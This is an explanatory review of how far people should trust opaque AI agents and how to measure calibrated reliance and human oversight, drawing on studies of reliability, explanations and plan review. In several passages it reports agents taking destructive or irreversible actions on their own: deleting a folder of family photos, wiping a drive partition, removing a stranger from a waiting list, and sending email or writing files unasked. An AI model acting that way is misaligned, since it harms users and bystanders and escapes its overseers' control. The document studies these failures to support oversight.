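# Opaque and transparent AI agents: calibrating trust and matching human supervision to the stakes

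## What is an opaque agent, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as searching a folder, editing a file, buying something or sending an email. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with ordinary software that carries out the model's instructions. A person gives the agent a goal in everyday language, and the agent works out the steps. Often the person cannot see why the agent takes a step, and sometimes cannot see that it has taken one. Such an agent is opaque, or a "black box". Much of the vocabulary for discussing how far to trust agents and how closely to supervise them comes from earlier work by engineers and psychologists on autopilots and factory controllers.

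Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, uses four conditions instead of choosing one of the existing definitions. A system must work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps (at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), be able to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Most of these are matters of degree, so *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks at how much work a system does between the points where a person takes part, rather than sorting systems into agents and non-agents.

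It is easier to describe how an agent works than to define the word. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a programmer gives a Claude model a list of tools and the form of input each one accepts. When the model's output contains a structured request for a tool, separate software runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation. The model then produces its next output, which may be another request, and the loop continues until it gives a final answer or something halts it. The model "never runs anything on its own", so it can write an email without tools but needs a tool to send it.

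Suppose a student tells an assistant to find the notes from the last project meeting, write to the professor about a point the notes leave unclear, and send the message. This task is slightly adapted from *Assistant or Actor?*, for which Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 students use an agent called OpenClaw. The assistant finds the notes with a few tool calls that search and read files without changing anything. It drafts the email without a tool, because the model only has to produce text, as any chatbot does. Sending the email takes one more tool call, which includes the recipient, subject and body. The email stays on the student's machine until the software runs that call and sends it to the professor's inbox.

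After an agent requests an action, software can delay running it until a person has looked at the request. This is not always possible, because some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers and usually finish before the calling program sees any sign of the operation.

The gap between a system's output and any action taken on it gives people a chance to catch errors. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a recognition system that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a guard decides what happens next, the guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and the error ends there. If the same system controls a weapon, nobody may be able to stop it. The recognition error is identical and equally inexplicable in both cases. Staufer and colleagues make the same distinction between chatbots, which often do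 harm when somebody acts on their output, and agents, which can do it directly.

### Four things a user may not see

Wood and Rebera treat opacity as the degree to which parts of a machine are unknown. Following the researcher Jenna Burrell, they say it depends on the person as well as the machine. A system is opaque in practice if somebody with more skill or time could understand it, and opaque in principle if nobody could. For example, a programmer can read a log of typed system commands that most other people would not understand. With agents, at least four different things can be hidden, so it helps to specify which.

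One part of an agent that can be opaque is the model's internal workings. A large neural network contains an enormous number of learned values, and Wood and Rebera argue that such systems are opaque in both senses, because there is too much to inspect and because no human wrote or necessarily oversaw what the system learned. This opacity affects the developer as well as the user.

The agent's reasons and plan can also be hidden, including why it picked these notes and not last month's, what it will do next, and how uncertain it is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds tool failures and the activity of sub-agents (agents that handle parts of the job) to the list of things a user can only infer from logs, explanations and outcomes. Many agents display a running commentary on their reasoning, which is evidence about the process, but the quality of that evidence is a separate question.

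An agent's actions and their side effects can also be opaque. Wang and colleagues, who classified 695 publicly reported incidents, use "limited visibility" for cases where users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or will do next. In one, a person asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop, could not see which files it was removing, and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. They found 38 such incidents, but the count includes only publicly reported cases, so it is a poor guide to how common the problem is. Milder cases occur in routine tasks. When Pochampally and colleagues had OpenClaw plan a two-day schedule, it also wrote a file to the student's directory, and 8 of the 20 participants said they were surprised. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 73.9% of survey respondents reviewed their agent's changes by hand,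 yet 62.6% expressed doubt about the actions agents claimed to be taking.

The last is the agent's record of success, which users seldom have in a form they can use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a single success rate is not enough. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time over many tasks. Agent A always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task repeatedly, taking the success rate p for that task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over tasks. Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give Agent A, but Agent B's failures follow no such pattern, so its success on a task yesterday is only weak reassurance that it will succeed today.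 A record may also describe a version no longer in use, since developers may retrain a model within months or weeks, as Wood and Rebera point out.

Transparency is what a user can learn about an agent's plan, actions, reasons, uncertainty and record of success. An agent can be transparent in some of these respects and opaque in others. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 10 provided detailed traces of their actions along with visible reasoning, and 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. Twenty-five of the 30 disclosed no internal safety results, so users of at least five of the ten products with detailed traces could follow the agent's actions but had no such results to consult. A company could also publish thorough test results for an agent that shows its users only a finished answer.

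### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve" a person's goals when that person is vulnerable and uncertain of the outcome. "Agent" here also covers people and older kinds of automation. Reliance is behaviour: accepting, checking, correcting or refusing the agent's work. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

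Lee and See acknowledge that the most widely used definition at the time was a different one. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. The two definitions are reasonably compatible if willingness results from weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. But separating attitude from behaviour is useful in practice because reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability. A student who lets the agent send an email they haven't read five minutes before a deadline may not trust it at all. If so, it would be a mistake to infer trust from that decision, or to expect the student's behaviour to improve once their trust was corrected.

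Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, namely what the agent can in fact do. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See call an excess of trust overtrust and a shortfall distrust. Calibration is harder to measure than to define, and it may not always apply. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that it presupposes a fixed goal and a correct answer to compare the machine's output with, and that many real decisions have neither. In the student's request, the agent either found the right notes or it did not. But there is no such correct answer for whether a draft strikes the right tone with a particular professor, and the student may only discover what to say after reading a version that gets it wrong. Calibrated trust is therefore a clearer notion for the search than for the draft, though the draft can still contain plain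 errors, such as a misquoted date.

Lee and See sort the information that trust should rest on into three bases. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether they intended the present use. People infer one basis from another. For example, they guess at the process from good results, or expect good results because they know the purpose. Lee and See report that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several bases and fragile when it rests on one.

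This partly explains why opacity matters for trust. An agent that hides its reasons and plan withholds most of the information about its process. If it also hides side effects, the user can judge its performance only by the visible result, which may look fine even when the agent has left a stray file in the wrong folder. A few past successes and a general impression of the company that made the product can still lead the user to trust the agent strongly, but they give the user little basis for judging whether that much trust is warranted.

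*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, not malicious use, and it leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often caused by repeated false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The student would misuse the agent by letting the email go out when the agent had read the wrong notes, and would disuse it by searching the folder by hand even though the agent finds files well. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect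 on human performance and leave the operator whatever tasks remain. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a user's bad reliance is not always the user's fault.

### Stakes and human involvement

How much it matters to misjudge whether to trust an agent depends on the severity of the harm its action could cause (how large it is), its reversibility (whether anyone can undo it) and its reach (whether it affects people other than the user). The probability of error determines how often to expect the harm.

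Rabanser and colleagues use a classical formula from risk analysis, in which risk is the probability that an agent violates a constraint multiplied by the expected severity of the violation. They give low, medium and high severity the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks therefore has the same risk, 0.01, as one that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks. Few people would consider the two equal if the second agent had deleted their database. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide such rare disasters.

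Whether an action can be undone often depends on details the user never thinks about. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's agent Antigravity, while clearing one project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, so recovery largely failed. They also describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system would let it do, and could not restore the person's place. That harm was small, but it fell on someone who had never dealt with the agent or its user. Messages can also affect other people in ways that are hard to undo. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), which classifies the effects of actions in phone apps, includes effects on other users because a recipient may think less of the sender or learn something that cannot be "unseen".

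*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human oversight" for the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Wood and Rebera distinguish a human in the loop, without whose intervention the system cannot complete its task, from a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must take part, and there are many levels between doing everything by hand and leaving the agent alone. Being in or on the loop does not guarantee control. For example, a student who is on the loop while an agent sends an email realistically has no time to object. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents also turn the user into an overseer, so the student who wanted to save effort on the email is also responsible for checking it.

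### One agent, three kinds of trust

Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that tracks the separate functions of a machine rather than the machine as a whole. The term is useful for the student's request because its three steps require different amounts of trust. Finding the notes requires little, provided the agent may read that folder, because an error does little harm and the student can open the file to check. Drafting the email requires trust in the agent's judgement, but only provisionally, since the student can rewrite every word. Sending is technically the easiest step, and an email tool will rarely fail at it, but it requires the most trust because it commits the student to everything the agent did before. If the agent picked the wrong notes, the draft will be fluent but wrong, and once it is sent, the professor will hold the student responsible for the mistake.

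The participants in the OpenClaw study seem to have felt this. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust at 3.90 for finding a deadline in a folder of documents and 3.10 for drafting and sending an email. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting rose from 2.85 to 4.65. Pochampally and colleagues did not have them rate drafting and sending separately. The closest task to drafting alone was comparing internship offers, since participants could ignore the agent's comparison. It scored 3.95 for trust and 2.50 for wanting to be asked. Choosing which file to submit for a grade also had high stakes, yet it scored 3.80 and 2.40, probably because the agent only named the file and the student would still have to submit it.

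The participants were 20 computer science undergraduates working with invented documents and a test email account, so the consequences they judged were largely imaginary. They also rated the email task as less successful than the file search (3.70 against 4.80), so some of the drop in trust may reflect worse work. That is a less convincing explanation for why they wanted the agent to ask first. All 20 mentioned that it had sent the email without checking with them, and one, who admitted telling it to send the message once it was written, still thought it should have stopped for a review.

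## How can one tell whether trust is calibrated?

The students trusted OpenClaw less to send an email than to find a deadline, but their ratings alone don't show whether they trusted it too much, too little or about the right amount for either task. Researchers usually test calibration by having people accept or reject a series of outputs from an AI system and comparing their choices with the right answers.

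### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones.

| | Agent is right (80) | Agent is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts (90)** | 76, correct acceptance | 14, over-reliance |
| **User rejects (10)** | 4, under-reliance | 6, correct rejection |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong actions that the user accepts, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right actions that the user rejects, here 4 of 80, or 5%. The user judges 82 of the 100 actions correctly.

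A user who accepted everything without looking would score 80%, so a score of 82% is only slightly better. Most of the actions are right, so the score mainly reflects how the user treats right actions and barely reflects that most of the errors got through. Accuracy is still the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 over-reliance and 8 under-reliance. A combined score can also improve without people getting any better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

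Whether a 70% over-reliance rate is tolerable depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong action compared with rejecting a right one. If the two are equally harmful, the user in the table does slightly better than someone who accepts everything. If accepting a wrong action is more than about five and a half times as harmful, the user would do better to reject all 100 actions, because the harm from accepting 14 wrong actions then outweighs the benefit of accepting 76 right ones.

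A user's acceptance rate can match the agent's accuracy even if the user cannot tell right actions from wrong ones, so comparing the two rates is a poor test of calibration. By that measure, the user in the table is somewhat too trusting, because they accept 90% of actions and the agent is right 80% of the time. But a user who accepted 80 of the 100 actions at random would pass. On average, they would accept 64 right actions and 16 wrong ones, and reject only 4 of the 20 wrong actions. They would therefore make 68 correct judgements, well below the 80 they would make by accepting everything.

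### Resolution and specificity

The random user lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Suppose an agent handles equal numbers of file searches and emails, and gets 95% of the searches and 65% of the emails right. If a user expects 80% from both, their trust is calibrated on average but has no resolution, and they will probably check the searches too much and the emails too little.

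Besides functional specificity, Lee and See describe temporal specificity, which means that trust follows changes in the agent's capability from one moment or situation to the next. For example, an agent that books train tickets well may start failing when the railway redesigns its website. A user who trusts the agent because of six months of successful bookings will be slow to notice, though that trust was reasonable the week before.

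Trust can be specific without having much resolution. A user may correctly believe that the agent is better at searches than at emails, but expect it to succeed at 81% of searches and 79% of emails. To detect this, an experimenter has to measure trust or acceptance at several levels of capability instead of relying on a single overall rating.

### What the person would have done alone

The two-by-two table leaves out what the user would have decided without the AI. If a person and an AI system make the same mistake independently, the table records over-reliance even though the system changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer a question, see the AI's advice, and answer again. They set aside the cases where the person and the AI agreed at the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

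Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person started wrong, got correct advice and switched to it) ÷ (all cases where the person started wrong and got correct advice)

Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person started right, got wrong advice and rejected it) ÷ (all cases where the person started right and got wrong advice)

Relative AI reliance measures how often a person corrects a mistake after receiving good advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often a person resists bad advice. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge would score 1 on each.

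Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was wrong by design on half of the 16 reviews. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. These people therefore kept their own answer about 70% of the time, both when they were wrong and the advice was right and when they were right and the advice was wrong. This looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to tell good advice from bad, so Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous when they interpret the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree.

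When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.87% while relative self-reliance stayed about the same, at 69.45%. This is some evidence that people became better at telling good advice from bad, though the rise was only borderline significant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. Looking at only one ratio would have made those explanations seem clearly successful or clearly unsuccessful.

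These measures are harder to use with agents, because people seldom write their own version of an email before asking an agent for one. Raees and Papangelis also point out that the usual approaches assume the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Such approaches therefore suit an agent that asks permission for each action better than one that works alone for an hour and returns a finished result.

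### Relying too much, or at the wrong times

Another problem is that accepting a wrong action is not always a mistake in judgement. If everything the user could have known indicated a 95% chance that the action was right, accepting it was sensible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree:

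γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

Here a is the final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation and y_H is the person's own initial answer. The appropriate level is whatever γ the ideal decision-maker would have. Guo and colleagues then measure how much people lose by departing from the ideal, using four average payoffs:

- R₀ is the payoff from always following whichever of the person and the AI does better overall.
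- R is the payoff from making the best choice between them in each case, given the available information.
- Rₘ is the best payoff open to somebody who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the payoff the real person got.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Two kinds of loss follow:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

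Suppose a person and an AI agree on 60 of 100 questions and are right on 50 of those. On the other 40, the AI is right 25 times and the person 15 times, and there are enough clues to tell who is right each time. With one point for each right answer, always following the AI earns 75 points and choosing perfectly earns 90. The person follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, including 21 of the 25 where it is right, and earns 77. Following it in the best 30 cases would earn 85. The person therefore loses 5 points by following the AI too often and 8 by following it on the wrong occasions. Divided by the 15-point gap between always following the AI and choosing perfectly, these give a reliance loss of 0.33 and a discrimination loss of 0.53. Telling this person to be more sceptical would address only the smaller loss.

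Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law-school admissions test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more than they should have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. If that is typical, telling people where an AI makes mistakes will help more than reminding them that "AI can make mistakes".

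The payoffs can also make a deleted database count for more than a misspelt word, which simple error rates cannot do. However, the method requires an estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker could have done. This is difficult to estimate when every case is a different piece of text, so Guo and colleagues approximate it with upper and lower bounds.

### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

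People's reports of how much they trust an agent are easier to collect than data on their behaviour, but they are an imperfect guide to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found only a moderate correlation (0.425) between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw highlighted words accepted correct advice more often than those who did not, but a questionnaire would have missed this effect because average trust was nearly the same in both groups (4.40 and 4.45 respectively on a seven-point scale).

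Ratings can also change more than behaviour does. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. Participants' reliance on the AI fell less than their trust ratings. This is only one experiment, but the result is plausible because a person can lose some trust in an agent and still find checking its work too much trouble. People may likewise feel in control of an agent while approving actions they never asked for.

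Questionnaires about a person's general attitude to automation may be even less informative. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. An employer who chose supervisors for their low complacency scores would have chosen the people who missed more failures, though this was only one condition of one experiment.

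It is also unclear what people mean when they rate their trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. After each one, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its quality. The researchers compared these answers with the AI's actual performance on the cases each person had seen. Participants hardly distinguished between the three questions, and their answers did not become better calibrated over time, perhaps because nobody told them which assessments were correct. Users of agents often lack this feedback too, since an agent may overlook a file and never report it.

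### What trust in an agent should track

All these measures need a standard for what the agent can do. Its average success rate is an incomplete standard, as the comparison of Agent A with Agent B showed. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail.

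An agent is consistent if it does the same thing in the same circumstances. If a customer-service agent approves an identical refund request on three attempts out of five, its success rate is 60% or 40%, depending on which answer is right, but its consistency score on that task is only 0.04 out of 1 in either case. Consistency was low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Consistency matters most to someone who wants to stop checking the agent's work. It matters less for brainstorming, where an agent that always produced the same ideas would be of little use.

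An agent is robust if it still performs well when conditions change. Most models did so when tools failed, but many were sensitive to rewording that kept the meaning the same. A user who has seen an agent handle "cancel my subscription" therefore has only limited reason to expect it to handle "end my plan".

Rabanser and colleagues judge an agent's predictability by the confidence it reports in its own work. Here "calibration" describes the agent, not the user. If an agent is calibrated, the actions it reports with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether the agent reports more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every action and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user decide which actions to check. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two properties in one score, which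 is 1 minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over tasks. This agent would score 0.84. An agent that reported full confidence in every success and none in any failure would score 1.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. So a recent agent's confidence may roughly match its success rate over a month's work but be of little help in judging whether a particular email it drafted is right.

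The newest models broke safety constraints much less often on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. Overall reliability, which excludes safety, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even as accuracy rose. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and one software setup for each. But the results suggest that people who raise their trust in line with headline accuracy will tend to raise it too far.

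Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because a person reviews an assistant's work. How much the review helps depends on the reviewer. The user in the table caught only 6 of 20 errors, so about 84% of the actions that went ahead were right, compared with 80% without review.

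### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol think researchers apply calibration to many decisions it does not fit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in an unfamiliar trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the length, and the hiker takes that path. But the path has no trees for shelter, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips and injures their head. The two-by-two table would count the hiker's choice as correct acceptance.

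Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, a person knows the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. In a large-world problem, some of this is unknown and may be unknowable. Their complaint about missing goals and answers is therefore about using calibration in large worlds. They add that the standard must stay fixed, but it may shift if the AI changes what its user believes or wants. Many of the questions people ask AI systems are large-world problems. For example, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer.

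The hiker is not a very good example, however. Lee and See define trust in terms of the person's goals, and the hiker's goal was presumably to get home safely. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but the hiker trusted it about safety, which is the kind of calibration failure that functional specificity describes. The table gets this case wrong only because it scores the recommendation on distance rather than safety.

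A more general reply is that a better formal measure can handle the difficulty. Guo and colleagues' framework allows for uncertainty about outcomes and for any set of payoffs. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only once someone has decided what the payoffs are. This seems right, and the problem is most serious when the AI influences what the person wants. Suppose the student reads the message the agent has drafted to the professor and comes to like its tone. If a researcher scores the draft by whether the student ends up satisfied with it, the agent gets credit for changing the student's standard. Scoring it by what the student wanted beforehand is no better, because the student did not yet know what they wanted. More data on the agent's reliability would not solve this problem.

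But Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is valuable for well-specified problems, and many of agents' tasks are well specified. There is a clear answer to whether an agent sent an email to the right address or paid the correct amount. Nobody needed to examine the agents' values to recognise that deleting the family photographs and the drive partition were mistakes. For actions like these, it makes sense to ask whether people's trust matches the agent's reliability.

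Benk and Sokol also point out that delegating a decision to an AI is only one way to cope with uncertainty. People can, for instance, adopt a rule in advance or proceed in small steps. A user who doesn't know how reliable an agent is can still forbid it to delete anything, or have it move ten files and check the result before letting it move the other thousand.

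## Does seeing how an agent works help people rely on it correctly?

Rules set in advance and small steps limit the damage an unreliable agent can do, but they don't help people recognise bad work. Showing users more of the agent's plan, actions and reasons might help them learn when to rely on it.

Seeing how an agent works could make people trust it more, or it could make them better at telling its good work from its bad work, and one can happen without the other. For example, a user without explanations might accept 76 of an agent's 80 right actions and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. If explanations led the user to accept 79 right actions and 18 wrong ones, trust would rise but four more errors would get through. If the user instead accepted 76 right actions and 7 wrong ones, half as many errors would get through, though the user would accept fewer actions overall. A company that judged its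 explanations by how often people accept the agent's work would prefer the first result, even though it lets more errors through.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's plans with those of a conventional planning program and found signs that trust can change separately from accuracy in judging plans. The model's explanations made people more accurate at judging plans but had little effect on trust. Letting the model refine its plans showed some potential to raise trust but did not significantly improve accuracy. Both trust and accuracy depended mainly on whether the plans were correct.

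### What an agent can show

The best-known account of what an agent should display is a model that Jessie Chen and co-authors proposed in 2014, before today's agents, to help people working with agents keep track of what is going on. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) discusses the model. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) explains that it builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness and on Lee and See's three bases of trust. In Endsley's theory, a person who is aware of a situation notices what is happening, understands it and can anticipate what will happen next.

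The model has a level of transparency for each of these. At level 1, the agent shows what it is doing and what it is trying to achieve. Level 2 adds its reasons, and level 3 adds what it expects to happen. For the student's email, a level 1 display might show that the agent has opened the notes from 12 March and is drafting a message to the professor. Level 2 would add that the agent chose those notes because they were the most recent in the folder. Level 3 would add that the agent will send the message as soon as it finishes the draft, and that it is unsure whether a later meeting took place.

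The level 3 display would help this student most because it shows both the doubtful assumption and how little time is left. But a higher level is not always better. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) found that level 1 explanations improved people's performance, while level 2 explanations increased their trust in the agent but didn't help them do the task.

Reviews that combine many studies don't settle whether transparency helps. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies of transparency in automated systems and could not conclude that it improves task performance on average. Transparency may still help in some settings and do harm in others, because an average can hide both effects.

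*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it, which would mean explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. But the figure is not very dependable. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies that lacked the necessary statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews. They also give two quite different values for what appears to be the same test statistic, and the individual results varied widely. Even a sound estimate would show only that trust rose with explainability, not whether the systems deserved that trust.

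### The cost of checking

Experiments with simpler AI systems had already suggested that more information is not always better. In 2016, René Kizilcec studied an online course in which students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, but a short explanation of how it worked prevented this. Adding the figures behind the grade cancelled out the benefit.

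In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), participants estimated the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how the model calculated its answer were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had more to take in. Bansal and colleagues (2021), whose law-school questions Guo and colleagues reanalysed, found that explanations of the AI's answers made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

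Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) got a better result when an AI system suggested routes out of mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. This makes sense because following a marked route is much quicker than finding one. Explanations that were laborious to check did not reduce over-reliance.

The cost of checking may reconcile these results. In a simplified version of the argument, it is worth checking an agent's work when

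p × d × H > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the probability that the work is wrong, d is the probability that a check would reveal the error, H is the harm this would prevent, and c is the time or effort the check takes. Suppose a user thinks an agent's spreadsheet has a 5% chance of containing an error that would take an hour to fix later, and that a check would find it 80% of the time. Checking then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average. If the check takes ten minutes, the user may reasonably skip it.

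An explanation can change any of these quantities. A marked route through a maze lowers c and raises d. A page of figures raises c. A fluent argument for an exam answer may lower the reader's estimate of p while leaving c about the same, because the reader still has to work through the question to find a flaw. This would produce the pattern Bansal and colleagues found, in which people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

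People don't do this calculation explicitly, and the formula leaves out habit and boredom. But it suggests that experiments may underestimate how carefully people check when a lot is at stake, because participants usually have little to lose from a mistake. It also suggests judging a display by whether it makes errors quicker to find, not just by whether it contains more information.

Another option is to require effort by having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people rely less on wrong advice when they do this. The precaution is reasonable for a medical diagnosis, but it defeats the purpose of having an agent draft a student's email, because the student would have to write the email first.

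### Taking part in the plan

Many agents show a plan before they start, which seems easy to check. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in an agent's planning and actions would improve their trust and the results. Its results come from 248 people recruited online, who used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. Everything took place in a simulation, so no real money changed hands.

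He and colleagues assigned participants to four groups of 60 to 64 people, who could take part in the agent's planning, its execution, both or neither. Participants involved in planning could add, delete, rewrite and split the plan's steps, while the others took the plan as it stood. For participants involved in execution, the agent proposed each action, and they could approve it, give feedback or specify a different one. For the others, the agent ran the whole plan by itself.

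All participants did the same six tasks in random order and said, for each task, whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome and whether they trusted the execution. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. For execution, they compared trust with whether the result was correct.

Involvement did not improve calibration. Participants' trust in the plan was calibrated 50% or 51% of the time in every group, and their trust in the execution was calibrated between 64% and 66% of the time (excluding cases where they had made the plan worse). Involvement also had no significant effect on questionnaire ratings of trust.

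The results by task are more revealing than the averages. These are for the 63 people who let the agent plan and act alone:

| Task | Agent's plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
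| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Success ranged from 0% to 98%, while trust ranged only from 79% to 94%, a pattern Lee and See call poor resolution. The table also shows a weakness in how He and colleagues scored trust in plans. They counted people who trusted the credit card plan as miscalibrated, although it usually worked, and people who trusted the Japan plan as calibrated, although it nearly always failed. The 50% figure therefore isn't very informative, but by either standard people were bad at telling which plans would succeed.

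The currency task shows how a plan can look right and still fail. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and, separately, sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it missed one of them. Comparing the plan with the request wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the plan included both transactions. To notice it, people had to remember from the tutorial how the software turned steps into actions.

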